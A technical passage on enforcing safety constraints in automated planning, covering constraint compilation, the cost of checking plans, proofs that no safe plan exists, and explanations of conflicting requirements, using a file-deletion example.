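Regression also works for numeric constraints. *Dealing with Numeric and Metric Time Constraints in PDDL3* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2024) extends TCORE to handle them, under the name NTCORE. To regress a numeric condition, the compiler replaces each variable with the value the action gives it. If more than 10 GB of the tape must always stay free and backup(A) uses 4 GB, the condition free > 10 becomes free − 4 > 10, so the backup requires more than 14 GB free beforehand.

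For deadlines, NTCORE adds a counter that every action increases by one. Suppose a private file that becomes readable must be private again within three steps. A second variable records when the file became readable, and if it is still readable after three steps, no further action is possible. These deadlines are measured in actions rather than minutes, so they limit how long a file stays readable only if all actions take about the same time.

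The basic version adds many conditions to actions that could never break the constraint. Finding exactly the relevant actions would be as hard as planning, so an improved version, NTCORE+, uses a fast test that may keep some irrelevant actions but never drops a relevant one. For example, an action that only increases free space can't violate a lower limit on it. On 512 problems, NTCORE+ solved 351, the basic version 289, and OPTIC, the best native planner, 71. OPTIC could not run on 192 of the problems, but on the remaining 320, NTCORE+ still solved 190 compared with OPTIC's 71.

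The native planners did better in three domains with few numbers, including a numeric version of TPP, where MIPS-XXL solved 25 problems and NTCORE+ only 12. The same compiler paired with an older planner, Metric-FF, solved 27.

### Choosing between the approaches

Grounding with TCORE is the best default for problems of moderate size, especially those with many constraints. A modeller can check beforehand whether grounding is feasible by grounding the problem without its constraints.

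Lifting makes sense if grounding fails and there are only a few constraints, preferably with a planner that doesn't ground either. It also helps with safety, because a person can read seven rewritten actions and check whether the new preconditions express the intended rule, but can't realistically do that for 21,000.

In robotics, grounding in advance may be impossible because the planner generates new objects, such as grasps and trajectories, while it searches. Zaman and Neary's compiler SAM-TD is designed for this case. It regresses the transitions of an automaton through the action schemas and adds an atom called Valid that is true at the start and that the goal requires. An action that violates a constraint remains possible but deletes Valid, and no action can restore it. A standard heuristic immediately detects that the goal is unreachable, so the planner doesn't compute motions for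 a forbidden plan. The constraints can refer only to the symbolic part of the state, not to the geometric facts that the planner generates during search.

Changing the planner, or using one with native support, is worthwhile mainly when the constraints only forbid things and an answer has to come within seconds. It is also an option if the available planner can't handle conditional effects. Compiling always constraints adds no new conditional effects, but compiling the other four operators does. In *An Effective Polynomial Technique for Compiling Conditional Effects Away*, Gerevini, Percassi and Scala remove these effects from the model instead, so the planner can stay unchanged. Like Nebel's translation, theirs splits an action into several simpler ones, but it uses the structure of the effects to reduce the number of atoms and shorten the plans. The modeller should compile the constraints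 before splitting the actions, so that the constraints don't apply to the artificial states between the parts of an action.

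## What it costs to check constraints action by action

A program has to test each constraint again for every action the planner considers, whether the constraint is part of the planner's code or a compiler has written it into the actions. A single test usually takes little computation. Checking a finished plan takes one round of tests per step, which is also quick unless the plan is very long. Finding a plan that passes can take far more computation, because the planner may have to try exponentially many candidates.

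### Testing one action

According to Weld and Etzioni, testing an action against a constraint takes O(ec) time, where e is the number of literals in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraint. The planner compares each effect literal with each constraint literal to find opposites, such as ¬file(A) and file(A).

Suppose an action has 4 effect literals and the administrator has written 10 constraints of 6 literals each. The test takes 4 × 10 × 6 = 240 comparisons, so a plan of 30 actions takes 7,200, which is negligible for a computer. The planner runs the test only when it adds a new action, so reusing an action already in the plan requires no more comparisons. But it also has to test actions that it later discards, and 10,000 of those would add 2.4 million comparisons.

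When the test finds a possible violation, the planner also has to pay for a repair:

| Repair | Cost |
|---|---|
| Refuse | constant |
| Disavow | linear in the size of the initial state, where the planner looks for the effect |
| Confront | linear in the length of the effect's condition, which the planner negates |
| Evade | the time it takes to regress the new subgoal through the action |

The bound has a catch, because c counts the literals after conversion to conjunctive normal form ("or" clauses joined by "and"). The rule on-tape(f) ∨ file(f) already has this form, but other constraints can become exponentially longer. Suppose at least one of ten remote sites must always hold a verified copy of an archive:

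(copy₁ ∧ verified₁) ∨ … ∨ (copy₁₀ ∧ verified₁₀)

This formula has 20 literals. Each clause of the converted formula contains one literal from every pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clauses of ten literals, or 10,240 literals. With twenty sites, the converted formula would have about 21 million literals.

A forward planner doesn't have this problem, because it can evaluate the original formula in each state with at most 20 lookups. Regression also works on the formula as written. In a partial-order planner, the modeller could introduce an atom for "site i holds a verified copy", which would shorten the constraint to ten literals. But every action that changes a copy or its verification would have to update that atom.

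### What quantifiers add

Weld and Etzioni's planner tests remove(A) only against the constraint's instance for file A, so the amount of work doesn't depend on how many other files are on the disk. A program that evaluates a "for every file" constraint in a complete state may have to check every file.

Nested quantifiers multiply the work. Suppose no two of the administrator's 200 confidential files may be readable at the same time:

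∀f ∀g (f ≠ g → ¬readable(f) ∨ ¬readable(g))

This formula has 200² = 40,000 instances. A rule about three files at a time would have 8 million. In general, b nested quantifiers over n objects produce nᵇ instances, which is why the nesting depth appears as an exponent in Mantenoglou and colleagues' bound for LiftedTCORE.

If quantifiers can be nested to any depth, evaluating a formula in a single state is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself. Evaluation needs little memory because it can go through the values of one variable at a time, but thirty nested quantifiers over just two objects give about a billion combinations.

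Two techniques reduce the number of instances a planner has to test in practice. The forward planner TLPlan (Bacchus and Kabanza, 2000) uses bounded quantifiers, each with an atom that limits its range, as in ∀[f: readable(f)]. TLPlan finds the objects that satisfy this atom in the current state and tests the rest of the formula only for them. If three of the 200 files are readable, the rule above has nine instances to test instead of 40,000. TLPlan also stops testing at the first counterexample.

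The other technique is to test only the instances that an action can affect. If the constraint was true before the action, the other instances are still true. For example, making file A readable affects only the 399 pairs that contain A. TCORE and LiftedTCORE use the same reasoning to leave an action unchanged when regression returns the original formula.

This saves less work if the action has a quantified effect, as with clear(d), which affects every file in the directory. Constraints with "there is" can also require a wider search. If at least one administrator must always be logged in and one of them logs out, the program has to check whether another is still logged in.

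### Constraints on the order of events

To check a constraint on a series of states, the program needs a record of what has happened so far. Bacchus and Kabanza's method, formula progression, keeps this record in the constraint itself. After each state, the program rewrites the constraint as a formula that the rest of the plan has to satisfy. They developed the method to give planners advice, such as never to take apart a tower of blocks that is already correct, but it also works for safety rules.

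The rules for rewriting a formula in state s are:

- A formula without temporal operators becomes "true" or "false", depending on s.
- "next φ" becomes φ.
- "always φ" becomes Progress(φ) ∧ always φ.
- "eventually φ" becomes Progress(φ) ∨ eventually φ.
- "φ until ψ" becomes Progress(ψ) ∨ (Progress(φ) ∧ (φ until ψ)).

The program rewrites the parts of "and", "or" and "not" formulas and replaces a quantified formula with its instances. It then simplifies the result, for example by reducing "false ∧ φ" to "false".

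Suppose that a confidential file A may be readable for only one state at a time. In linear temporal logic the rule is

F = always (readable(A) → next ¬readable(A))

The program publishes A and then either hides it again or makes a backup of B first:

| State | Is A readable? | Formula to rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | no | F | F |
| after publish(A) | yes | F | ¬readable(A) ∧ F |
| then after hide(A) | no | ¬readable(A) ∧ F | F |
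| or after backup(B) | yes | ¬readable(A) ∧ F | false |

Publishing the file adds a requirement for the next state. Hiding the file meets that requirement and returns the formula to its original form. If the program makes a backup instead, the formula becomes false, and the planner discards that sequence of actions and everything that could follow it.

Bacchus and Kabanza proved that a series of states satisfies a formula exactly when the states after the first satisfy the rewritten formula, so the planner never discards a plan that could have met the constraint. Without quantifiers, each rewriting takes time linear in the length of the formula. Progression also avoids the proofs that led Weld and Etzioni to reject general temporal logic, because it evaluates the formula only in states the planner has reached.

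Without proofs, however, the planner can miss violations that have become unavoidable. Suppose an alert has to follow every publication. Once A is readable, the formula contains "eventually alert", and that part stays even if the program has shut down the only mail server. Progression never turns it into "false", so the planner keeps searching. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents based on language models, describes a comparable limit. It found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce safety rules, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons.

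TLPlan's search procedure also needs a change before it can enforce safety rules. It checks whether a new state satisfies the goal before it rewrites the formula, and if the goal is satisfied, it returns the plan immediately. The last state therefore never goes through the check. In the disk example, TLPlan could return

backup(A), remove(A), remove(B)

although the last action destroys the only copy of B. This does no harm when the formula is only advice about where to search. For safety, the program has to rewrite the formula first and then test the goal. It also has to decide what happens to an "eventually" that is still open at the end. Bacchus and Kabanza mention an additional check for this, which treats the last state as if it repeated forever, but they did not need it for their purpose.

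Automata and monitoring atoms, which the compilers use, record the past in other ways:

| Method | Record of the past | Work at each step | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | the rewritten formula | rewriting the formula | the formula can grow during the search |
| Automaton | an internal state | moving to the next internal state | the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula |
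| Monitoring atoms | at most one atom per constraint | evaluating one or two regressed formulas | works only for a fixed set of constraint forms, such as those of PDDL3 |

Building an automaton amounts to working out in advance every formula that progression could produce. In the example there are only three (F, ¬readable(A) ∧ F, and false), so an automaton with three internal states is enough. Progression produces only the formulas that the search meets, which is an advantage when many are possible. But the simplification rules that Bacchus and Kabanza list don't merge duplicates. If A stays readable for ten states without an alert, the formula contains "eventually alert" ten times unless the program removes the copies. The planner must also treat two identical states as different if their formulas differ, because the same continuation may be allowed from one and forbidden from the other.

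Constraints that refer only to the past are easier to handle. Whether "somebody has approved this" is true now depends only on the current state and on whether it was true one step earlier, so one atom can store the answer. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) gives a polynomial reduction from goals of this kind to standard planning. Gabaldon combines progression with preconditions in *Precondition Control and the Progression Algorithm*, extracting conditions from temporal formulas and adding them to action preconditions, which a program can check by regression. These preconditions may refer to earlier states as well as the current one.

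### Checking a finished plan

A plan validator starts from the initial state and executes the plan on the model, one action at a time. It checks the preconditions before each action, the constraints after each action, and the goal at the end. With the 30 actions and 10 constraints from the earlier example, it evaluates 60 literals in each of 31 states, which is at most 1,860 lookups. This is fewer than the planner's 7,200 comparisons because the validator has complete states and doesn't have to compare every effect with every constraint. The validator needs more lookups than the planner needs comparisons if the constraints apply to every file on a large disk and the validator evaluates all their instances in every state.

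Bacchus and Kabanza give three conditions under which checking a plan against a temporal formula is tractable. The quantifiers must range over sets of limited size and be nested to a limited depth, and the program must be able to look up individual facts efficiently.

The best-known validator is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox developed it for the third planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). They wanted an independent program even for planners that had been proved correct, because such a proof depends on its author's reading of the planning language. The project's web page, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, also lists PDDL3, which introduced trajectory constraints.

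VAL can check plans in which actions take time. Suppose a backup lasts four minutes and the tape must stay unlocked throughout. VAL treats the start and end of the backup as two separate actions and checks that the tape is unlocked after each event between them.

Quantities that change continuously are harder, because a violation can occur between two actions. Howey and colleagues give the example of a condition that must hold for every t between 0 and 3:

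t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0

The expression is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1. Checking only the two end points would miss the violation, so VAL has to find where the expression crosses zero. To make this feasible, Howey and colleagues restrict the rates of change so that every quantity is a polynomial in time. One restriction is that a quantity's rate of change may not depend on the quantity itself, which excludes exponential growth.

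If a plan fails, VAL also outputs suggested repairs. Howey and colleagues used this feature in a space operations project where people wrote the plans and could correct and resubmit each one until it passed.

### Finding a plan that passes

Each step of a plan is easy to check, but a validator's running time depends on the length of the plan, which can be exponential in the size of the problem. For example, a problem with 30 atoms can have about a billion states. If its actions work like a binary counter, the shortest plan has to go through every state, and the validator has to check about a billion steps.

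*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) uses a short recursive procedure to show that polynomial memory is enough to decide whether a plan exists. To find out whether one state can be reached from another in a given number of steps, the procedure tries every state as a possible halfway point and checks each half the same way. For a plan of a billion steps, it only has to store about 30 halfway points at a time. But it may have to try a billion states at each of the 30 levels, which would take far too long to be practical.

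Bylander also proved that the problem stays PSPACE-complete if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* that the case of one precondition and one effect is NP-hard, but its exact complexity is still unknown.

The disk example belongs to one of the few easy classes of planning problem. Each action has only positive preconditions and a single effect, and Bylander showed that planning with such actions takes polynomial time. A planner can first use the actions that make atoms true and then the ones that make atoms false, which here means making all the backups before removing anything. The rule about copies doesn't change this, because it adds the precondition on-tape(f) to remove(f), and that precondition is also positive.

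Other constraints can take a problem out of the class that is guaranteed to be solvable in polynomial time. For example, the rule that A and B must not be readable at the same time adds the precondition ¬readable(B) to publish(A). If actions can have any number of preconditions and some of these are negative, planning is PSPACE-complete even with a single effect per action. A particular problem with such a rule may still be easy.

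Weld and Etzioni make a similar distinction when analyzing their own planner. They could bound the cost of each test, but found it harder to estimate how constraints affect the number of plans the planner explores. Refusing an action leaves fewer options to try, which can speed up the search. But it can also remove all the short plans, so the planner must search much deeper or never stops. Confronting and evading leave the number of options unchanged but can add subgoals.

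### Checking every ordering of a plan

One way to check a partly ordered plan is to execute every sequence it represents. The plan for two files has six sequences. With ten files, each of which needs a backup before its removal, there are 20!/2¹⁰ sequences, or about 2.4 quadrillion, which is too many to execute in practice.

If the actions have no conditional effects, it doesn't have to. In *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation* (1994), Nebel and Bäckström give a test that takes polynomial time. A precondition p of an action a passes if it meets three requirements:

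- p is true at the start, or an action that must come before a makes it true.
- No action that could come either before or after a makes p false.
- If an action that must come before a makes p false, another action makes p true again between that action and a.

They proved that a plan works in every order exactly when all its preconditions pass the test. The plan for the ten files has 30 preconditions to test, and ten of them require the tape copies that make the removals safe. The test is closely related to one David Chapman published in 1987 for his planner TWEAK.

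All the preconditions should be tested together. If some actions in a plan may fail because their preconditions are false, deciding whether a single atom must be true at a given point is co-NP-complete, even without conditional effects. The polynomial test avoids this difficulty because it accepts a plan only if no action can fail.

With conditional effects, the three requirements are no longer enough, because what an action does depends on what came before it. Suppose file A is in the directory `old`, and a plan contains three actions in no particular order: clear(old), clear(new) and a move of A from `old` to `new`. There are six possible orders, and A survives only in this one:

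clear(new), move(A), clear(old)

clear(old) deletes A if it runs before the move, and clear(new) deletes A if it runs after. A larger plan can contain a long chain of conditional effects, each determining whether the next one occurs. Chapman proved that checking such plans is NP-hard, and Nebel and Bäckström classify the problem as co-NP-complete. A single bad order shows that a plan is unsafe and is easy to check once found, but nobody knows an efficient general method for showing that no bad order exists.

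Weld and Etzioni's planner avoids this problem because it commits to a repair as soon as it adds an action. Suppose it confronts the harmful effects of both clear commands on A. It then has two subgoals: A must not be in `old` when clear(old) begins, and A must not be in `new` when clear(new) begins. The move achieves the first, so the planner places it before clear(old). The initial state satisfies the second, but the move would undo it, so the planner places the move after clear(new). The planner thus finds the one safe order without examining the other five.

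Checking whether an action threatens a link takes little time, but choosing repairs can take much longer, because the planner has to decide how to deal with each dangerous effect before it knows whether the rest of the plan will work. If a plan has 20 such effects and each could be either confronted or evaded, there are about a million combinations, and in the worst case the planner has to backtrack through all of them.

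## When no safe plan exists

Testing each action against the constraints shows that the plan has done no harm so far, but not that a safe way to the goal remains. Suppose the tape in the disk example has 4 GB left, and backup(f) requires enough room for f. The program backs up A, which fills the tape, and then removes A from the disk. Both actions pass the test, because A was copied before it was removed. Usage is now 91 GB, and the program is stuck. B no longer fits on the tape, removing B without a copy breaks the constraint, and removing C only brings usage down to 90 GB, when the goal is to get below 90.

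That order was impossible from the beginning, but a program can also lose a safe plan. Suppose 8 GB are free on the tape and the program can also back up a 1 GB log file. Doing so breaks no rule, but it leaves 7 GB, enough for A or B but not both. A planner that completes its search before acting can backtrack from there, but an agent that acts while still planning may not be able to.

Losing a file isn't inevitable in either case. Classical planning assumes that nothing changes unless the program acts, so the program can keep every file safe by stopping. But it can't reach the goal without violating a safety constraint along the way.

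### Recognising hopeless states early

In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) developed ways for a forward planner to recognise such states. An avoid condition ϕ is a formula without temporal operators that must be false in every state of the plan, including the first. This requirement is equivalent to "always ¬ϕ" in PDDL3. In the disk example, ϕ is "some file is neither on the disk nor on the tape". A state is ϕ-unsolvable if every route from it to the goal passes through a state where ϕ is true, or if there is no route at all.

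The simplest planner discards a state only when ϕ is already true in it. To discard more, Steinmetz and colleagues look for ϕ-traps. A set of states is a ϕ-trap if it meets two conditions:

- ϕ is true in every goal state that belongs to the set.
- Every action that leads out of the set starts or ends in a state where ϕ is true.

From inside such a set, the program can neither reach an acceptable goal state nor leave without a violation, so every state in the set is ϕ-unsolvable. In the disk example, the states in which the tape is full and does not hold B form a ϕ-trap. No action leads out, because backup(B) needs room on the tape and no command frees any space there. Reaching the goal would violate the constraint, because B must be off the disk and would then be on neither the disk nor the tape. The program enters this trap with its first action, backup(A), so the planner can discard the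 resulting state without searching further from it. Without the constraint, the set would not be a trap, since remove(B) would lead straight to the goal.

One way to find traps is to list all combinations of k facts before the search and delete those that fail the conditions, repeating until none fail. The trap above needs only two facts. With four or more, the method often required too much computation.

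The planner can also learn traps while it searches. Once it has explored a group of states and found every way out closed, it marks them as hopeless and works out which facts made them so. Suppose one such state has A only on the tape, B and C on the disk, and the tape full. The locations of A and C play no part in the failure, so the planner records only that B is on the disk and the tape is full. It can later discard the same state without C on the disk, with no further search.

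Another approach is to use an abstraction, which groups states into blocks that ignore some details. If every path from a block to a goal block passes through a block in which ϕ is true everywhere, all states in the starting block are ϕ-unsolvable. The difficulty is choosing which details to keep. Suppose the blocks record only where B is. Then backup(B) followed by remove(B) seems to be a safe path. When the planner tries this path on the real problem with a full tape, the backup fails, so the planner splits the blocks by how much room is left on the tape. In the refined abstraction, the only path from "tape full, B on the disk only" leads through "B nowhere". The planner keeps splitting blocks until no safe path remains, it finds a real plan, or the number of blocks reaches a limit.

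### What the experiment found

Steinmetz and colleagues tested these methods on 573 solvable and 290 unsolvable problems, with limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. Some problems came from existing benchmarks in which an avoid condition was hidden in the action descriptions. Others were transport problems with forbidden combinations of roads. To create these, they repeatedly computed a plan and prohibited using two or three of its roads together, until no plan was left. The resulting problem was unsolvable, and dropping the last prohibition made it solvable.

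| Method | Found a safe plan (of 573) | Found a cheapest safe plan (of 573) | Proved that none exists (of 290) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬ϕ added to every precondition and the goal | 43 | 34 | 37 |
| Automaton compiled into the problem | 93 | 110 | 40 |
| Derived predicate for ϕ | 152 | – | 65 |
| Discarding states where ϕ is true | 271 | 192 | 83 |
| The same, with traps of two facts | 279 | 196 | 125 |
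| The same, with traps of three facts | 273 | 194 | 137 |
| The same, with learned traps | 269 | 194 | 107 |
| The same, with learned traps and traps of two facts | 279 | 198 | 139 |
| Abstraction, testing ϕ along with other errors | 262 | 184 | 86 |
| Abstraction, testing ϕ first | 162 | 88 | 100 |

On solvable problems, recognising hopeless states early made little difference. In three of the domains, a safe plan never became impossible before ϕ was true, so the extra analysis only took time. Early recognition mattered much more on unsolvable problems, where the planner has to rule out every possible plan. The best combination of traps proved 139 of them unsolvable, compared with 83 for simply discarding violations. On problems that both methods finished, it visited about 216 times fewer states on average (geometric mean).

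The first three rows are compilations. TCORE was not in the test, so their poor results don't count against it. Adding ¬ϕ to every action forces the standard translator to expand a large formula repeatedly, which can take exponential space. TCORE adds only the regressed condition, and only to actions that could affect the constraint.

Even the best method failed on more than half of the unsolvable problems. Steinmetz and colleagues built many of these problems to be difficult, so the failure rate may be lower on others. Still, a planner that must decide whether to refuse an order will sometimes run out of time.

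### Proving that no safe plan exists

A forward planner can show that no safe plan exists by visiting every state it can reach without a violation and finding that none meets the goal. With 4 GB left on the tape, there are only ten such states, and A or B is still on the disk in each.

Weld and Etzioni's planner may never finish, because it searches through plans, and a plan can always get longer. Suppose the program can also retrieve a file from the tape and erase a tape copy. To make room for B, the planner adds an action that erases the copy of A. The safety test then requires A to be on the disk, so the planner adds an earlier action to retrieve it. But A has to leave the disk again, which requires room for a new copy, so the planner tries erasing the copy of B. It can keep adding actions forever, because each unfinished plan is new even though the states it passes through repeat. Leaving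 C aside, there are only five safe states, and a forward planner would soon detect that it had visited them all.

A proof doesn't have to list the states. It is enough to find an invariant, a property that meets these conditions:

1. It is true in the initial state.
2. No permitted action can make it false.
3. It is false in every goal state.

The program then can't reach the goal, because the property holds wherever it goes. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, write such proofs as inequalities over variables that are 1 if an atom is true and 0 if it is false. For the disk, the invariant includes three of them:

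file(A) + on-tape(A) ≥ 1

file(B) + on-tape(B) ≥ 1

on-tape(A) + on-tape(B) ≤ 1

The first two express the safety constraint, and the third holds because the tape has room for only one of the files. (The full invariant also has to record how much room is left after each backup.) Adding the first two inequalities and subtracting the third gives

file(A) + file(B) ≥ 1

so at least one of the two files is always on the disk, while the goal requires both to be gone.

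An independent program can check each step of this proof without repeating the search. Dold and colleagues argue that nobody should accept a planner's claim of unsolvability without checking it. People routinely run a validator on a finished plan, but a claim that no plan exists comes with nothing to execute, and a bug that makes the planner skip states could produce a false one. Their certificates cover a more general claim, that no plan costs less than a given amount. They modified the standard search algorithm A* to produce these certificates with modest overhead.

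Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, point out that plans are usually short, but such proofs, or certificates of unsolvability, can be exponentially long in the worst case unless NP equals PSPACE. To certify unsolvability for problems in which actions take time, they use a translator to turn the problem into an automaton, a fast model checker to analyse it, and a certificate checker to check the result. The model checker doesn't have to be free of bugs, because the certificate checker would catch a false result. But a bug in the translator could lead to a valid certificate for the wrong automaton, which would prove nothing about the original problem, so Wang and Abdulaziz formally verified the translator as well as the certificate checker.

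### What a refusal should report

If the program rejects an order without giving a reason, the administrator can't tell whether the order is impossible or the planner is just too slow.

The program should first state whether it proved that no safe plan exists or stopped searching before finding one. In both cases it should leave the files alone. If it has a proof, it should supply the certificate. After a timeout, the administrator could allow more time or try another planner. An agent that has already acted should also list its actions, because they may have changed the disk.

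The administrator also needs to know whether the constraints caused the failure. A second run without them would find the plan remove(A), remove(B), which shows that the order is possible but unsafe. If this run failed too, waiving a safety rule would not help. But the second run doesn't show which constraints block the plan, and there may be hundreds.

### Finding the requirements that clash

In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) study problems with more goals than the available fuel or money allows. They look for minimal unsolvable goal subsets, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, though dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable. In one example, an elevator can't transport passenger 3 together with any other passenger, so the answer to "Why don't you transport passenger 3?" is that doing so would mean leaving out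 everyone else.

The members can also be requirements on the plan's actions, such as avoiding a busy road or delivering two packages with the same truck, which Eifler and colleagues compile into goals. Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues extended the method to temporal formulas in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, so a safety constraint can be a member too.

The administrator's order involves five requirements:

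- Space: usage is below 90 GB at the end.
- Copy-A, Copy-B and Copy-C: the file in question is always on the disk or on the tape.
- Tape: the program writes at most 4 GB to the tape.

Eifler and colleagues' method of systematic weakening starts with the full set and calls a planner. If there is no plan, it drops each requirement in turn and tries again, and it continues from every set that is still unsolvable. Here the full set is unsolvable. Dropping Space, Copy-A, Copy-B or Tape makes it solvable, but dropping Copy-C doesn't help, because C already has a copy. The method therefore continues with the other four. Every smaller selection from these belongs to a set that the planner has already solved, so six calls are enough to find the only minimal conflict:

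{Space, Copy-A, Copy-B, Tape}

The same analysis distinguishes other reasons for a refusal. If the order is impossible even without the constraints, some conflict contains no constraint. If a file D is already lost when the program starts and the rule must hold at all times, the requirement for D is a conflict by itself. The administrator can then see that the problem is the missing file, not the order.

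In the worst case, the number of planner calls is exponential in the number of requirements. Eifler and colleagues tested the approach on 1,517 problems in which the budget was too small to achieve all the goals. When the budget was a quarter of what all the goals required, their best configuration found all conflicts in 1,026 problems. When it was three quarters, no configuration did so in more than 580, because the planner had more possibilities to search in each call. A standard optimal planner solved 828 of the original problems, which had no budget limit. If the planner runs out of time on a selection of requirements, the analysis can't determine whether that selection is a conflict.

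### What relaxing each requirement would allow

The order is possible only if somebody gives up at least one requirement. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) finds the options using minimal correction sets, the smallest sets of requirements whose removal makes the rest achievable. Each correction must include at least one requirement from every conflict. The disk has one conflict among four requirements, so there are four corrections, each removing one requirement.

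With several conflicts, the choice is less obvious. Suppose the program also has to finish within five minutes and each backup takes six. This adds two conflicts, {Space, Copy-A, Deadline} and {Space, Copy-B, Deadline}. A larger tape alone is no longer enough, and neither is more time, but the two together are. The administrator could also drop only Space, give up both copies, or extend the deadline and give up one copy.

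A conflict can often be removed without dropping a requirement entirely. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann, in *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, look for the smallest change to a resource or time limit that removes the conflict. In their example, a Mars rover could upload two samples if its upload window opened three time units earlier or closed one unit later. For the tape, the method would try 5, 6, 7 and 8 GB, and only 8 GB would be enough. Solving each version from scratch would repeat work, since any plan that fits on a smaller tape also fits on a larger one. One of their algorithms carries over what the planner has already achieved. Another stores the states it could not enter under the current limit and continues from them when the limit rises. Both did better than solving each version from scratch.

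Applied to each member of the disk's conflict, the idea gives these options:

| Requirement | Smallest change | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | accept exactly 90 GB | backup(A), remove(A), remove(C) | no file lost, 90 GB used |
| Copy-A | waive the rule for A | backup(B), remove(A), remove(B) | A lost, 87 GB used |
| Copy-B | waive the rule for B | backup(A), remove(A), remove(B) | B lost, 87 GB used |
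| Tape | provide 8 GB | backup(A), backup(B), remove(A), remove(B) | no file lost, 87 GB used |

In the first row, which is easy to overlook, the program misses the target by the smallest possible margin. An administrator who chose 90 as a round number may be happy to accept this result.

### Who should choose

Logically, the four corrections are equivalent, since each removes one requirement and leaves a solvable problem. The planner has no basis for choosing between them unless somebody has ranked the requirements. Weld and Etzioni's ranking lets the planner give up only the goal. The planner may still describe the other options, as long as it does not act on them.

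The right person to ask depends on the requirement. The administrator can change the target for disk space because they gave the order. Only the owner of A can say whether A is worth keeping. Nobody can change the tape's capacity, but someone can insert another tape. If the owner of A does grant an exception, it should cover only that file and that order, because deleting the general rule would expose every other file.

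Eifler and colleagues' framework can restrict the choice in advance by separating hard goals, which every plan must achieve, from the goals it analyses for conflicts. If the administrator has no authority over other people's files, the three copy requirements should be hard goals. The conflict then shrinks to {Space, Tape}, and the program lists only two options, accepting 90 GB or waiting for a larger tape.

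There is some evidence that this kind of explanation helps people choose. Eifler (2025), in *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning*, ran a study with 100 participants in each of three domains, and those who could see the conflicts were better at finding good trade-offs. But there are soon too many conflicts to read. Fouilhé and colleagues asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon, with 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. Participants could ask about any conflict, but only 19 of them found the best selection within the 15 minutes allowed.

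About half of them used a language model that translated their questions and put the answers into plain words. They found it more helpful than fixed templates, but their plans were not significantly better. The model interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether its summaries of the conflicts were correct, and a wrong summary could leave out the one option that loses no files. A program that explains a refusal this way should therefore also show the planner's own list of clashing requirements.

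## Soft constraints: cleaning up, preferences and penalties

Since a soft constraint never forces the program to refuse an order, the planner needs a way to limit the damage when no plan can satisfy the constraint. For restore constraints, Weld and Etzioni used a second round of planning, without numerical penalties. Most later systems assign a penalty to each violation and look for the plan with the lowest total penalty.

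### Cleaning up after the plan

In Weld and Etzioni's procedure, the planner first ignores the restore constraints and looks for a plan that reaches the goal and respects every dont-disturb constraint. It then goes through the actions of that plan and runs the violation test on each effect again, this time against the restore constraints. If an effect could break one of them, the planner does the following:

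- If the instance of the constraint was already false at the start, it does nothing.
- If the instance was true at the start, it adds the instance as a new goal.
- If a quantified effect changes many objects, it adds a goal for each affected object whose instance was true at the start.

The planner then extends the plan to achieve these clean-up goals. When it runs out of ways to achieve one, it abandons that goal and tries the next.

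Suppose the constraint is restore(compressed(f)) and a user wants to print a compressed report. The first phase produces the plan decompress(report), print(report). Since compressed(report) was true at the start and decompressing makes it false, it becomes a clean-up goal. The planner adds compress(report) at the end, because printing needs the decompressed file.

Cleaning up can make a new mess. In Weld and Etzioni's example, wiping a kitchen counter drops crumbs on a clean floor. The planner therefore also tests the actions it adds in the second phase, and can plan to sweep the floor or catch the crumbs as they fall.

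### When the first phase picks the wrong action

Suppose two commands can print a compressed file. One replaces the file with an expanded version and prints that, while the other prints directly from the compressed file. No command can recompress a file. Only the second command is tidy, but nothing in the first phase favors it. If the planner picks the one that expands the file, the clean-up fails and the file stays expanded, even though a tidy plan exists.

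Weld and Etzioni describe this failure for two unnamed actions. The planner could revise its earlier choices whenever a clean-up goal fails, but they warn that this might make it search through every possible way of reaching the goal.

The problem did not occur in the cases they examined, and they gave two reasons. First, most actions in software and kitchens are reversible, partly because people design these environments to be easy to tidy, for example by providing undo commands or dishwashers. Second, they conjectured that a partial-order planner can usually achieve the clean-up goals in any order without undoing the ones it has already achieved. When both conditions hold, the extra work grows linearly with the length of the original plan. When a clean-up goal is impossible, the planner may search forever for a way to achieve it, so a practical version needs a time limit.

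The procedure cannot rank one violation against another. Suppose the rule about tape copies is a restore constraint and the tape has room for only one more file. In the first phase, the planner plans to remove files A and B. In the second, it inserts a backup before one removal and leaves the other file without a backup, so the file that survives is the one whose goal was handled first.

Some changes are impossible to reverse, and some resources have to be used up. Weld and Etzioni suggested a further constraint, min-consume, which would require the program to use as little of a valuable resource as possible. They pointed out that the planner might have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least, which is the kind of optimisation they had tried to avoid.

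### Turning soft goals into action costs

By the planning competition of 2008, many planners could already minimise the total cost of a plan's actions. Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, showed that such planners need no further extension to handle soft goals. In their model, a soft goal is an atom p with a value u(p), which a plan earns if p is true at the end. If c(π) is the total cost of the actions in plan π, its utility is

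u(π) = (sum of u(p) over the soft goals that π achieves) − c(π)

The compiler adds a free action called `end`. The original actions are possible only before it, and the following two are possible only after it:

- collect(p) costs nothing and requires p to be true.
- forgo(p) costs u(p) and requires p to be false.

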